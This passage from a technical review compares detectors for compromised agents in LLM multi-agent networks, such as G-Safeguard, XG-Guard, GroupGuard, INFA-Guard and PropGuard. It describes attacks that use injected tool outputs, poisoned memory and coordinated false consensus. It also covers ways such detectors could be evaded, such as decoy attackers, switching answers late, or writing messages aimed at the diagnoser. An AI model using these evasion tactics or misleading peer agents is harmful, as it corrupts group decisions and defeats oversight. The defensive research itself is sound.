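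| Detector | Tool outputs | Poisoned memory, CSQA | Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, trained on the tool attack | 99.9 | 33.1 | 28.7 |
| G-Safeguard, retrained for each test | at least 99.8 | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| BlindGuard | 69.1 | 78.8 | 59.2 |
| XG-Guard | 83.0 | 88.0 | 39.6 |

After training on the tool attack, G-Safeguard did worse than guessing at detecting attackers with poisoned memories, with an AUROC of 33%. It usually rated these attackers as less suspicious than honest agents.

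Detectors that work without labels can fail too. XG-Guard's AUROC against the PoisonRAG attack was about 99% in its original tests but later fell to 40%. Yu, Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to a change of backbone model to GPT-5-mini, since the attack stayed the same. These detectors still depend on what honest agents normally write, which can change with the model.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues also tested BlindGuard and XG-Guard on recorded runs in which no agent had the role of attacker but the outcome could still be unsafe. Both methods mostly scored near or below 50%. The researchers explain that the agents in such runs tend to drift together, so no single agent stands out.

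### Knowing how many attackers there are

BlindGuard flags exactly as many agents as there are attackers, a number an operator would not know. Miao and colleagues defend this rule as a fair way to compare detectors, because some of the others gave high scores to nearly every agent, and a simple threshold would have cut off almost the whole network.

As the worked example shows, a threshold is difficult to set because each agent's score depends on the whole group, so an attack changes every score. In a network of eight honest agents, each scores −(1 + 7 × 0.9) / 8 = −0.91, and an operator who has seen only clean runs might set the threshold at −0.80. But if three of the eight are attackers, the honest agents score −0.69 and the attackers −0.54, so the threshold flags all eight.

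Miao and colleagues also tested a version that flags every agent scoring above 0.5, instead of a fixed number of agents. They must have rescaled the scores for this test, since under the printed formula, three attackers that closely resemble one another in a network of eight can't score above 0.25. In five of eight comparisons on CSQA, the final share of wrong agents was about the same as with the fixed number or slightly lower. In the other three, it was five to six percentage points higher. With poisoned memory in a star network, for example, 15.7% of agents were wrong with the threshold and 9.3% with the fixed number. They don't report how many honest agents the threshold cut off.

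Flagging too few agents also makes the results worse. When BlindGuard could flag only two agents, at least one attacker always remained. The final share of wrong agents rose by two percentage points in the tree and by about seven in the other topologies, judging by the MMLU results, which have the same undefended rates.

If there are no attackers, a rule that always flags three agents will cut off three honest ones. On questions without an attack, BlindGuard's accuracy never differed from the undefended network's by more than about two points, or one question in 60. But GPT-4o-mini can answer most of these questions without help, so the test doesn't show what would happen in a network whose agents depend on one another.

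Yu, Jiang and colleagues found greater harm. They set thresholds so that each detector would block 5% of harmless answers, then gave the agents other harmless tasks. BlindGuard blocked 12% to 30% of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the network's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 34.3%. XG-Guard did much less harm, lowering accuracy by at most 2.1 points on the three test sets. Yu, Jiang and colleagues blame both detectors' rescaling of scores within each conversation, which prevents a threshold set on one task from working on others. *SAIGuard* sets its threshold from the spread of errors in clean runs instead of flagging a fixed number of agents.

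### Runs with 20 and 50 agents

Miao and colleagues also ran BlindGuard in larger networks under the PoisonRAG attack. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that were wrong, first without a defence and then with BlindGuard.

| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.9 / 3.5 | 23.2 / 4.5 | 29.5 / 5.6 |
| 50 | 5.7 / 1.8 | 16.3 / 2.7 | 20.9 / 3.8 |

The defence prevented most of the spread at both sizes. But Miao and colleagues say all their test scenarios had exactly three attackers. If that includes these runs, the proportion of attackers fell from 37.5% in the network of eight to 15% in the network of 20 and 6% in the network of 50. With the similarities from the worked example, the gap between honest agents and attackers would grow from 0.15 with eight agents to 0.42 with 20 and 0.53 with 50. The larger networks would then be easier to defend because attackers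 are a smaller minority. If the proportion of attackers stayed at three in eight, the gap would remain 0.15 at any size.

The number of comparisons between agents grows with the square of the network's size, from 28 pairs for eight agents to 1,225 for 50. The comparisons still take far less computation than the language models. Three rounds took 0.53 minutes per question without BlindGuard and 0.56 with it.

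### Looking for suspicious words: XG-Guard

An attacker can hide a few decisive words in an otherwise ordinary reply, and a single embedding of the whole reply may barely reflect them. XG-Guard, the detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore computes an embedding for each word or word fragment as well as for the whole reply. It adds the reply's embedding to each word's embedding to give the word some context. A graph neural network then averages in information from neighbouring agents, and XG-Guard adds the original embeddings back so that what the agent itself wrote isn't lost.

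XG-Guard then averages all the agents' representations to get a "theme" for the conversation. It computes one theme for whole replies and another for words, and scores each agent by its distance from both. In training, the network learns to match agents to their own conversation's theme rather than to the theme of another conversation chosen at random. These mismatched themes replace BlindGuard's noise.

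The theme lets XG-Guard adapt to whatever the agents are discussing, and BlindGuard's score adapts in much the same way. The score compares an agent with every agent and averages the results, which is equivalent to comparing it once with the average of them all if all the representations have the same length. Both detectors therefore need an honest majority.

XG-Guard standardises the two scores and combines them as

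final score = reply score + c × word score

where c is the covariance of the two scores. It is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Suppose three agents have reply scores of −0.7, −0.7 and 1.4, and word scores of 0.7, 0.7 and −1.4. The covariance is about −1, so the final scores are −1.4, −1.4 and 2.8. XG-Guard has reversed the word scores to make them agree with the reply scores. This helps when an attacker's words have distorted the theme for words, but it also means that the word scores can't correct a mistake in the reply scores.

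The next table compares AUROCs averaged over the four topologies, again with three attackers and three flagged agents. The last two columns show two variants of XG-Guard, one that simply averages the two scores and one that leaves out the word scores.

| Attack and dataset | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | Simple average | No word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions, CSQA | 77.9 | 89.7 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
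| Altered instructions, MMLU | 83.2 | 93.2 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| Altered instructions, GSM8K | 66.6 | 97.8 | 61.1 | 87.6 |
| Tool outputs, InjecAgent | 85.8 | 99.2 | 47.9 | 90.7 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 81.3 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 94.7 |
| Poisoned memory, CSQA | 74.3 | 93.8 | 82.2 | 87.8 |

XG-Guard's individual results range from 87.1% to 99.6%, and it beats BlindGuard in all 24 settings. Against poisoned memory on CSQA, XG-Guard cut the average share of agents answering wrongly from 25.1% to 2.1%, while BlindGuard cut it to 14.4% and G-Safeguard to 5.4%. Its advantage over BlindGuard was smaller against altered instructions on CSQA, where 22.5% of agents were wrong with XG-Guard and 24.3% with BlindGuard.

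Word-level analysis accounts for only part of XG-Guard's gain over BlindGuard. Without it, XG-Guard still has a higher AUROC on every dataset except MMLU. Averaging the word scores with the reply scores reduces detection of the tool attack to slightly below chance. The links between agents seem to matter little in the version without word-level analysis, which had an AUROC of 87.56% in all four topologies on GSM8K and 90.67% in all four under the tool attack.

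XG-Guard uses different training settings for different attacks, even on the same questions, which weakens the case that it would do as well against an unknown attack. For CSQA, the learning rate was ten times as high for altered instructions as for poisoned memory, and the weight on the mismatched themes was a fifth as large. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect couldn't choose the settings this way.

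XG-Guard also uses the word scores to explain why it flagged an agent, by highlighting the words that contributed most to the agent's score. In the paper's examples, it highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation marks too, because the embedding model mixes information from nearby words into them. The paper gives only a few examples and does not test whether the highlights help people tell real attackers from false alarms.

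### Attackers that work together

Several attackers may do more damage if they coordinate. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against a tactic in which one attacker acts as a decoy, adding irrelevant text to draw attention, while the others stay subtle. In the chain, star and random graph, 17% to 19% of agents were wrong after three rounds with BlindGuard, about 20% with G-Safeguard, and 31% to 36% without a defence. But a decoy gains little against a detector that flags as many agents as there are attackers. With three attackers, the detector can flag the decoy and still have two flags left for its two partners. The tactic might work better if the detector could flag only one or two agents.

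Tao and colleagues designed GroupGuard specifically for coordinated attacks. They consider attackers that endorse one another to create a false consensus, join forces to discredit one honest agent, or form a closed group that rejects everyone else's contributions. GroupGuard has three layers, for monitoring, inducement and pruning.

**Monitoring.** A language model acting as an auditor classifies each message as support, questioning or information. GroupGuard then builds a graph of who supports or questions whom, and looks for clusters of agents that support one another. For a suspected false consensus, it gives the cluster the score

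suspicion = 0.5 × loyalty + 0.5 × aggression

Loyalty is the total weight of support within the cluster, divided by the number of ordered pairs of members. Aggression is the total weight of questioning aimed at outsiders, divided by the number of member-outsider pairs. Suppose two of five agents support each other, and each questions two of the three outsiders. If every link has a weight of 1, loyalty is 2/2 = 1, aggression is 4/6 = 0.67 and suspicion is 0.83. Two honest agents defending a correct answer against three mistaken ones could get the same score.

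To find attempts to discredit one agent, GroupGuard looks for an agent that receives unusually heavy questioning, is losing support, and has only a few critics. It measures how concentrated the criticism is by its entropy, which is low when most of it comes from one source, and requires the entropy to be below 0.6. Taken literally, this rule misses two attackers who each supply half the criticism, because the entropy is then ln 2, or about 0.69.

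**Inducement.** GroupGuard next gives the suspects multiple-choice questions about disagreements at work. Some answers accept criticism, while others rally allies against the critic. GroupGuard searches for the questions that attackers and honest agents answer most differently, using simulated agents already known to be one or the other. Tao and colleagues call GroupGuard training-free, and it does not train a neural network, but this search relies on labelled examples. An attacker that recognised the test could also choose the harmless answers.

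**Pruning.** GroupGuard permanently removes the outgoing links of the agents that fail the test.

The experiments used networks of five agents, two of them attackers, and 100 questions from each of five datasets covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In fully connected networks of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, the most successful coordinated attack misled the group on 46.4% of questions, compared with 31.6% for the more successful of two uncoordinated attacks. Tao and colleagues report this difference as an increase of up to 15%. The difference was 19 points for Qwen3-32B and 7 for Qwen3-235B. The coordinated and uncoordinated attackers also had different instructions, so coordination may not explain the whole increase.

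Averaged over the five datasets, GroupGuard's detection accuracy ranged from 71% to 88%, depending on the attack and the model, and G-Safeguard's from 71% to 86%. GroupGuard was more accurate in eight of the nine combinations of attack and model, but its average lead across all nine was only about one percentage point. After GroupGuard pruned the attackers it found, DeepSeek-V3.1 networks under the false-consensus attack answered 94.2% of questions correctly.

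Detection seems to depend mostly on the inducement questions. Against false consensus, monitoring alone was 63.4% accurate, which may be little better than never flagging any agent. Adding the questions raised accuracy to 83.2%.

Tao and colleagues also report precision of 71% to 90% and recall of 75% to 98%. With two attackers among five agents, GroupGuard would therefore have cut off 7% to 20% of honest agents, depending on the dataset and attack.

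GroupGuard's results for larger networks are doubtful. For 20 agents, Tao and colleagues report accuracies of 83.2%, 85.4% and 88.0% against the three attacks, and the figures for ten agents are each about one point higher. The 20-agent figures are identical to the detection accuracies reported for five DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, although the table for larger networks appears to measure how often the group answers correctly. The match suggests a copying error, so these results are weak evidence that GroupGuard works in networks of more than five agents.

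## Telling the source of a false claim from the agents it misled (INFA-Guard and PropGuard)

The detectors described so far divide agents into sound and suspect. Once an attack begins to succeed, honest agents repeat the false claim and start to write like the attackers, so a detector may flag them as well. Pruning then removes agents that could have recovered. INFA-Guard, by Zhou and colleagues, and PropGuard, by Yan and colleagues, try to separate the compromised agents that started a false claim from the misled agents that picked it up. Both then repair agents instead of cutting them off.

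### When honest agents begin to look like attackers

Yan and colleagues describe a case in which eight GPT-4o-mini agents choose the best definition of the "appeal to joy" fallacy. The right answer is A, and three attackers argue for D. In the opening round, the vote is five to three for A. After one exchange, the only vote for A comes from an attacker that pretends to concede while praising D. After another exchange, all eight agents answer D. The table shows the scores from PropGuard's graph neural network and how a fixed threshold of 0.5 would classify them.

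| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three attackers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores of the five honest agents | 0.00 | 0.19–0.44 | 0.62–0.93 |
| Agents above 0.5 | 3 attackers | 3 attackers | all 8 |

The threshold works perfectly for two rounds. In the third, the false positive rate jumps from 0 to 100%, and pruning would remove every link and leave the group stuck on a unanimous wrong answer. The AUROC stays at 100% throughout, so it doesn't reveal the failure. A threshold of 0.95 would have avoided this, but an operator would have had to know that in advance.

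In a second case, no score threshold separates the attackers from the honest agents. The agents are asked whether light fixtures count as fixed assets (they do), and three of them have poisoned memories containing the wrong answer. By the third round, the attackers score 0.82 to 0.84, while four of the five honest agents score 0.97 or more, which gives an AUROC of 20%. The two highest-scoring agents are still giving the right answer. One of them received messages only from an honest agent that received none, so the false claim could not have reached it. Pruning the three highest scorers would remove two correct agents and one misled agent, but no attackers.

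### How INFA-Guard models a misled agent

Removing the attackers doesn't stop a false claim from spreading if misled agents keep repeating it. Zhou and colleagues compared a defence that handled only attackers to one that also handled misled agents. After three rounds, leaving the misled agents alone raised the attack success rate by 11% in the memory-poisoning attack and by 30% in the tool attack.

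INFA-Guard is a supervised detector like G-Safeguard, but its training labels mark misled agents as a separate class. For each agent, its graph neural network receives the embedding of the latest reply, the change from the previous reply's embedding, and the average embedding of all replies so far.

| Agent | Its three replies | Latest, change, average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
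| Compromised | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 0, 9 |
| Misled in the third round | 1, 1, 9 | 9, 8, 3.7 |

The last two agents end with the same message, but only the misled one has changed its position. An attacker could exploit this by answering correctly at first and switching later. It would then produce the same numbers as a misled agent and probably get the milder treatment.

The network outputs two probabilities for each agent, one for being compromised and one for being misled. During training, an extra penalty connects them to the topology:

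penalty = P(misled) × (1 − highest P(compromised) among neighbours)² × (1 − highest P(misled) among neighbours)²

If an agent has a probability of 0.8 of being misled and all its neighbours have probabilities of 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.52. If one neighbour has a probability of 0.9 of being compromised, the penalty drops to 0.006. The network learns to label an agent as misled only if a neighbour could have misled it.

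Zhou and colleagues offer a proof that every misled agent has a compromised or misled neighbour, but this doesn't follow from their definition of a misled agent as any honest agent that changes from a right answer to a wrong one. An agent can do that after reading an honest neighbour that was wrong from the start, and that neighbour is neither compromised nor misled. This may not be rare, since about a quarter of agents are wrong on CSQA before any discussion.

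INFA-Guard applies the same idea again after scoring. If it has flagged an agent as misled but none of that agent's neighbours, it clears the agent when the nearest flagged attacker is more than two links away and the agent's probability shows no clear rise. Otherwise it keeps the flag and also flags the most suspicious neighbour. It also flags a neighbour when an unflagged agent's probability rises sharply. These rules can expose an attacker early, but they flag a neighbour even when the agent changed its answer without a neighbour's influence.

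INFA-Guard then replaces each flagged attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be compromised, including that agent's model, role, memory and tools. The copy keeps the attacker's links to other agents. INFA-Guard leaves misled agents in place and has a language model rewrite their latest replies.

Copying works when agents are interchangeable. In a network of specialists, a second copy of the agent that finds documents can't do the job of the one that selects evidence. Xu and colleagues found that pruning also stopped many runs in such a network from finishing. And if the agent with the lowest score is an attacker that the detector missed, copying it creates another attacker.

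### INFA-Guard beside G-Safeguard

The next table gives results for random graphs after three rounds. Each cell gives the attack success rate for agents, then the defence success rate for group decisions, both as percentages.

| Backbone model, attack and dataset | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, altered instructions, CSQA | 59.3 / 41.7 | 31.7 / 68.3 | 23.3 / 76.7 |
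| GPT-4o-mini, altered instructions, MMLU | 41.0 / 60.0 | 17.5 / 81.7 | 15.0 / 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, altered instructions, GSM8K | 18.0 / 81.7 | 6.7 / 93.3 | 6.7 / 93.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool outputs, InjecAgent | 67.5 / 33.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 | 2.1 / 98.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 38.3 / 63.3 | 18.0 / 83.3 | 6.1 / 96.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, altered instructions, CSQA | 79.3 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 78.3 | 13.4 / 86.7 |
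| Qwen3-235B-A22B, altered instructions, MMLU | 58.3 / 38.3 | 22.7 / 78.3 | 20.0 / 81.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, altered instructions, GSM8K | 11.0 / 90.0 | 3.3 / 96.7 | 3.3 / 96.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, tool outputs, InjecAgent | 14.3 / 86.7 | 7.3 / 93.3 | 3.7 / 98.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 44.0 / 53.3 | 13.3 / 88.3 | 8.7 / 91.7 |

INFA-Guard does at least as well as G-Safeguard in every row and leads by an average of nearly six percentage points on both measures. Most of the group results are consistent with a test of 60 questions, so its lead in group decisions on CSQA with GPT-4o-mini amounts to five questions. AgentSafe, which controls what data agents may pass to one another, did better than INFA-Guard under the tool attack with Qwen3 agents, where it reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%.

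The results by round partly support the idea that misled agents recover. Under the tool attack on GPT-4o-mini agents, the attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% between the first and third rounds with INFA-Guard, but rose from 9.3% to 13.1% with G-Safeguard. With poisoned memory, however, the rate was already much lower with INFA-Guard after the first round (6.1%, compared with 17.3% for G-Safeguard), and the gap hardly changed afterwards.

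Some of the gain may come from the model that rewrites the replies. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, and prompted it to give the correct answer. G-Safeguard uses no language model. Inspector, the reviewing agent from Huang and colleagues' study, also rewrote messages with GPT-4o but used no graph. It reduced the attack success rate on CSQA from 59.3% to 26.9%, close to INFA-Guard's 23.3%. With Qwen3 agents it barely helped, leaving 76.3% of agents wrong, compared with 13.4% for INFA-Guard, so rewriting by GPT-4o can't explain the Qwen3 result by itself.

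INFA-Guard adds only 7.2% to the text that the agents' models read and 9.3% to the text they write, while Inspector adds 227% and 75%. In networks of 20 and 50 agents, INFA-Guard kept the attack success rate near 9% after three rounds without retraining, compared with 20.9% and 17.3% without a defence.

### How PropGuard traces a claim to its origin

In the reported experiments, PropGuard acts after the agents finish their three rounds, so it can use the whole conversation as evidence but can't stop the false claim from spreading during those rounds.

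Like GUARDIAN, it represents each agent in each round as a separate node, so eight agents in three rounds give 24 nodes. Links connect each message to the replies that used it, and each agent's reply to that agent's next reply. A graph neural network scores the nodes from the text of the replies, after training first on artificially corrupted embeddings and then on labelled attacks. The three highest-scoring nodes become starting points, with ties going to the earlier round. The later steps also use the messages an agent received, its memory and its tool results.

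The inspector, a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B), begins at each starting point and sees the nodes around it. At every step it either adds one neighbouring node to a suspicious subgraph or stops. Yan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = λ₁ × F1 + λ₂ × Σ (p − γ)

F1 measures how well the chosen nodes match those the simulated attack really affected. The sum runs over the chosen nodes, p is a node's risk score, and γ is a fixed penalty per node, so adding a low-risk node lowers the reward unless it improves F1 enough. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Training compares eight explorations from the same starting point and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. The training graphs were all random, but the same inspector also worked on chains, trees and stars.

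Next, a diagnoser (GPT-4o-mini) decides whether each node in the subgraph is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. PropGuard keeps the harmful nodes and the links between them, and treats any of these nodes without an incoming link as a source. If the diagnoser wrongly flags a first-round node, that node always counts as a source because nothing precedes it.

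To repair each source, the same model then ignores the attacker's argument, deletes the poisoned passages or discards the tool output, and writes a new reply to the original task. Finally, PropGuard replays the conversation from there, rerunning in order every agent the source could have reached.

In the fallacy case, the three starting points were the attackers' opening replies. The inspector added one more node, and the diagnoser identified exactly the three attackers as sources. After the replay, all eight agents answered A.

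In the case about light fixtures, the search began from three honest agents and still reached all the attackers, but the inspector added 20 of the 24 nodes along the way. The diagnoser cleared four of these and kept 16. Only 13 replies in the conversation supported the false answer, so at least three of the nodes it kept were sound. The identified sources were the three attackers and one honest agent, and the replay again ended with all agents giving the right answer. Overall, Yan and colleagues report that PropGuard finds most of the true sources but identifies them less precisely, which fits the inspector's instructions to treat missing a compromised node as worse than including a sound one.

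### Accuracy, and the cost of the extra calls

Yan and colleagues also reran G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard. The table averages their results with GPT-4o-mini agents over the four topologies. Each cell again shows the attack success rate and the defence success rate.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions, CSQA | 50.8 / 50.4 | 26.5 / 74.6 | 27.1 / 72.5 | 18.3 / 80.4 |
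| Altered instructions, MMLU | 45.6 / 56.3 | 17.8 / 82.5 | 16.9 / 84.2 | 12.8 / 89.2 |
| Altered instructions, MATH | 25.2 / 74.6 | 22.8 / 77.5 | 24.3 / 77.1 | 8.0 / 92.5 |
| Tool outputs, InjecAgent | 45.5 / 54.6 | 22.3 / 80.4 | 19.1 / 82.9 | 7.7 / 95.0 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 36.1 / 65.8 | 15.4 / 84.2 | 9.5 / 90.0 | 6.3 / 94.6 |

INFA-Guard's advantage over G-Safeguard was smaller in the rerun. On the four datasets that both papers tested in random graphs, the attack success rate averaged 3.3 points lower with INFA-Guard than with G-Safeguard, compared with 8.5 points lower in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of results differ most under the tool attack, where the rate with INFA-Guard was 2.1% in the original and 17.7% in the rerun.

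PropGuard clearly performs best, but the MATH results suggest that it does more than undo attacks. Pruning the attackers hardly reduced the errors on MATH, so most of those errors were probably the agents' own mistakes. PropGuard cut the errors by two thirds, perhaps because repair and replay give the network another attempt at each problem. A comparison without attackers would show how much a second attempt helps by itself.

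A version of PropGuard that prunes the sources it finds, instead of repairing them, shows how much of the benefit comes from tracing and how much from repair. These results are for random graphs.

| Dataset | G-Safeguard | PropGuard with pruning | PropGuard with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 27.3 / 75.0 | 22.7 / 76.7 | 18.3 / 83.3 |
| InjecAgent | 25.3 / 76.7 | 10.3 / 86.7 | 7.3 / 96.7 |
| PoisonRAG | 18.3 / 80.0 | 11.3 / 85.0 | 7.7 / 93.3 |

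Replacing pruning with repair lowers the attack success rate by only three to four points but improves group decisions by seven to ten points. Against manipulated tools and poisoned memory, better tracing lowers the attack success rate more than repair does.

By the printed procedure, the fallacy case needed 27 extra calls after an original conversation of 24: four decisions by the inspector, four diagnoses, three repairs and 16 replayed replies. The light-fixtures case needed at least 53 extra calls, because poor starting points made the inspector go through most of the graph. Yan and colleagues call the added running time moderate and acknowledge that the lighter graph detectors are faster.

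### Can a language model find the source reliably?

The memory attack in these tests contains a clue that real networks may lack. According to the diagnoser's prompt, a clean memory holds only the task, while a poisoned one contains extra passages. An agent with reference material is therefore suspect before anyone checks whether the material is false. In practice, agents often have different documents in memory for good reasons. This clue may help explain why the attack success rate on PoisonRAG rose from 7.7% to 25.7% when Yan and colleagues removed the graph that includes memories and tool results.

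Tracing is much harder in failures that arise in ordinary work. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts mark the responsible agent and the decisive step. With the full record and the right answer to the task, the best method that only read the record found the agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Testing guesses by re-running parts of the system raised the figure for the step to 33.3%. A defender wouldn't normally have the right answer, and without it, reading the record found the step in 26.1% of cases.

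Detectors can also find planted errors through accidental traces of how they were inserted. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple classifier that read the words of one turn at a time and so couldn't compare a claim with anything said earlier. It found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. In another benchmark, models trained on the labels found nearly every planted error, but their success rate fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added harmless reasoning after the faulty step. PropGuard's scorer and inspector both learned from planted attacks, so they could depend on similar traces.

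Stronger models are good at finding where false content entered when that content is an explicit instruction. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's state at each step. In all ten trials of one test, a GPT-6 Astra auditor identified the step where an injected notice had entered. The system then restored the last clean state. But each session had only five recorded steps, and a notice that departs from the agent's instructions is easier to recognise than a plausible wrong answer in a debate.

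### Repair or removal

A repair model has to read the attackers' arguments, so it could be misled by them, a risk that pruning with a small graph classifier avoids. PropGuard uses GPT-4o-mini for diagnosis and repair, the same model that runs the honest agents the attackers had just persuaded. Its prompt warns it about manipulation and it sees more evidence than the agents did, which evidently helped. But the attackers in these experiments addressed only their fellow agents. An attacker that knew about the diagnoser could write messages to convince it that an honest agent was the source.

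Such a mistake also does more harm under repair. When G-Safeguard wrongly flags an honest agent, the group loses only that agent's contribution. A misled repair model can replace the agent's correct minority answer with the false one, which the replay then spreads under the honest agent's name. Using a different and stronger model for repair should reduce this risk, but it also makes it hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the defence and how much from the stronger model's help with the task, as with INFA-Guard's use of GPT-4o.

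Replay also assumes that the agents have only exchanged messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a restored agent can repeat an action, such as a payment, or regain a permission that should have lapsed. A system can record irreversible actions and exclude them from the replay, or take compensating steps such as a refund. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey counts deal with recovery, and none reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what resources it takes.

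For quiz debates, the evidence favours repair, since replaying a few replies takes little computation and keeps every agent. Where agents send emails or change files, cutting a suspect's outgoing links early is safer, because repair after three rounds may come too late. A system can also do both, quickly cutting links while a slower process looks for the source.

Instead of repairing replies, Xu and colleagues correct a model's internal activations, which requires access to the model itself. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) returns recently infected agents to an earlier state but treats older infections differently, since those agents may have no recent clean state to return to. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks individual claims instead of agents. It splits each message into statements that can be checked separately, records which ones support or contradict one another,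 and keeps unverified ones out of the context that agents trust. This could remove a misled agent's false statement while keeping the rest of its work.

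## Rerouting messages and checking them before delivery (TopoSHIELD and SAIGuard)

Replaying a conversation can correct a quiz answer, but it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. Two systems from 2026 try to act earlier and remove less. TopoSHIELD cuts the links most likely to carry an attack, and SAIGuard checks each message before its recipient reads it.

### Cutting links instead of agents

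*TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents with a spatio-temporal graph neural network, which combines information from linked agents, as G-Safeguard does, and also tracks how their interactions change over time. It uses this model to calculate a "node risk entropy" for each agent and an "edge attack conductivity" for each link. It then removes high-risk links and isolates groups of agents that appear compromised.

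Entropy usually measures uncertainty. If node risk entropy follows the standard definition, an agent with a 50% chance of being compromised has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with a 99% chance has only 0.08 bits. The highest scores would then go to the agents whose status is least certain, not to those most likely to be compromised.

Conductivity suggests how readily a link passes an attack on. A formula from *From Spark to Fire*, which models the spread of a single false claim, can illustrate the idea:

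chance that agent *i* newly adopts the claim = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the probability that neighbour *j* already holds the claim, and β is the probability that a message from an agent holding the claim persuades the agent that reads it. The original model uses one β for the whole network, but giving each link its own β is a simple way to represent conductivity.

Suppose a compromised agent X writes to A and B. A accepts X's claim with probability 0.8 per round. B can look up facts and accepts it with probability only 0.1. B also writes to A, with β = 0.5, and an agent that accepts the claim never drops it.

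| Intervention | A misled after two rounds | B misled after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 19% |
| Cut only the link from X to A | 5% | 19% |
| Cut all of X's outgoing links | 0% | 0% |

Cutting one link removes most of the danger to A, and anything useful that X finds can still reach A through B. But X keeps trying to persuade B, whose chance of being misled rises to 65% after ten rounds. A defender who cuts single links therefore has to keep reassessing the remaining ones.

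The same model implies that cutting links may only slow a claim's spread. A claim initially grows if β × ρ > δ, where δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. The spectral radius ρ measures how strongly the links feed back into one another, and it is at least 1 in any network where two agents write to each other. *From Spark to Fire* estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 in a decentralised network. With those values, the claim would initially grow as long as any two agents could still write to each other.

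The choice of link matters most when agents hold different information. *MESA* (2026) measured attack success separately for each link. In a customer service task, the average ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a mesh. In a debate task, it reached only 7%, because agents had more chances to check one another. Removing a whole agent also does the most harm in networks of specialists, so these networks have the most to gain from selective cuts.

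With GPT-4o agents, TopoSHIELD reduced toxicity by 58% while the success rate stayed above 90%. Huang, Wang and colleagues report that it suppressed attacks more efficiently and scaled better than existing defences. Toxicity measures harmful language, not false answers, so this result can't be compared with the error rates reported for G-Safeguard or SAIGuard.

### How SAIGuard tests a message

In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues start from an embedding hᵢ of each agent's role, memory, tools and past exchanges. When a message arrives for one agent, SAIGuard holds it back and builds a starting state for every agent:

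xᵢ = [hᵢ, mᵢ]

The vector mᵢ is the embedding of the new message for the recipient and a list of zeros for every other agent. A graph neural network then spreads the message's influence along the links, much as averaging spread C's unusual number through the four-agent chain. Each layer represents one round of communication. The experiments use two layers, so the simulation covers the next two rounds, although the agents talk for three rounds after their opening replies.

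The simulation doesn't predict what any agent will write. Training uses only conversations without attacks, and in the printed procedure it never compares the simulated states with the agents' later replies. Instead, a decoder learns to rebuild the simulated states xᵢ and their pooled summary g, which represents the whole system. As in GUARDIAN, a large error marks something unusual:

agent error = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

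system error = ‖ĝ − g‖²

x̂ᵢ and ĝ are the rebuilt versions. SAIGuard compares these errors with thresholds from clean runs:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the clean errors from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the errors follow a normal distribution. Shi and colleagues set k to 3 and found that detection was stable for k between 2 and 4.

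Suppose five clean runs give errors of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The median is 2, the MAD is 1 and the threshold is 6.4. If the last error were 40, this threshold would stay the same, but one set at the mean plus three standard deviations would rise to about 55 and let most attacks through.

SAIGuard treats a message as suspect if the system error or any agent's error exceeds its threshold. It blocks a malicious message from outside the network, and in the experiments it replaces a malicious prompt with a harmless one. If an attacker has altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again. Rewriting works only if the sender is honest, since a compromised sender could repeat the false claim.

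### Does the system-wide check matter?

Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a test on six agents. A tool attack on one of them changed no agent's state by more than 3.00% but changed the combined state by 51.78%. They conclude that an attack can look harmless at each agent and still disturb the whole system.

The size of this effect probably depends on the method used to combine the states. If six similar states each move by at most 3%, their average can't move by much more than 3%. It could move by 52% only if the original states almost cancelled out, which is unlikely for agents working on the same task.

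The system error also does not affect what SAIGuard blocks in the version that checks several messages at once. In that version, an alarm triggers a second step that blocks only messages whose agent error exceeds the agent threshold, so if the system error alone raised the alarm, every message would go through.

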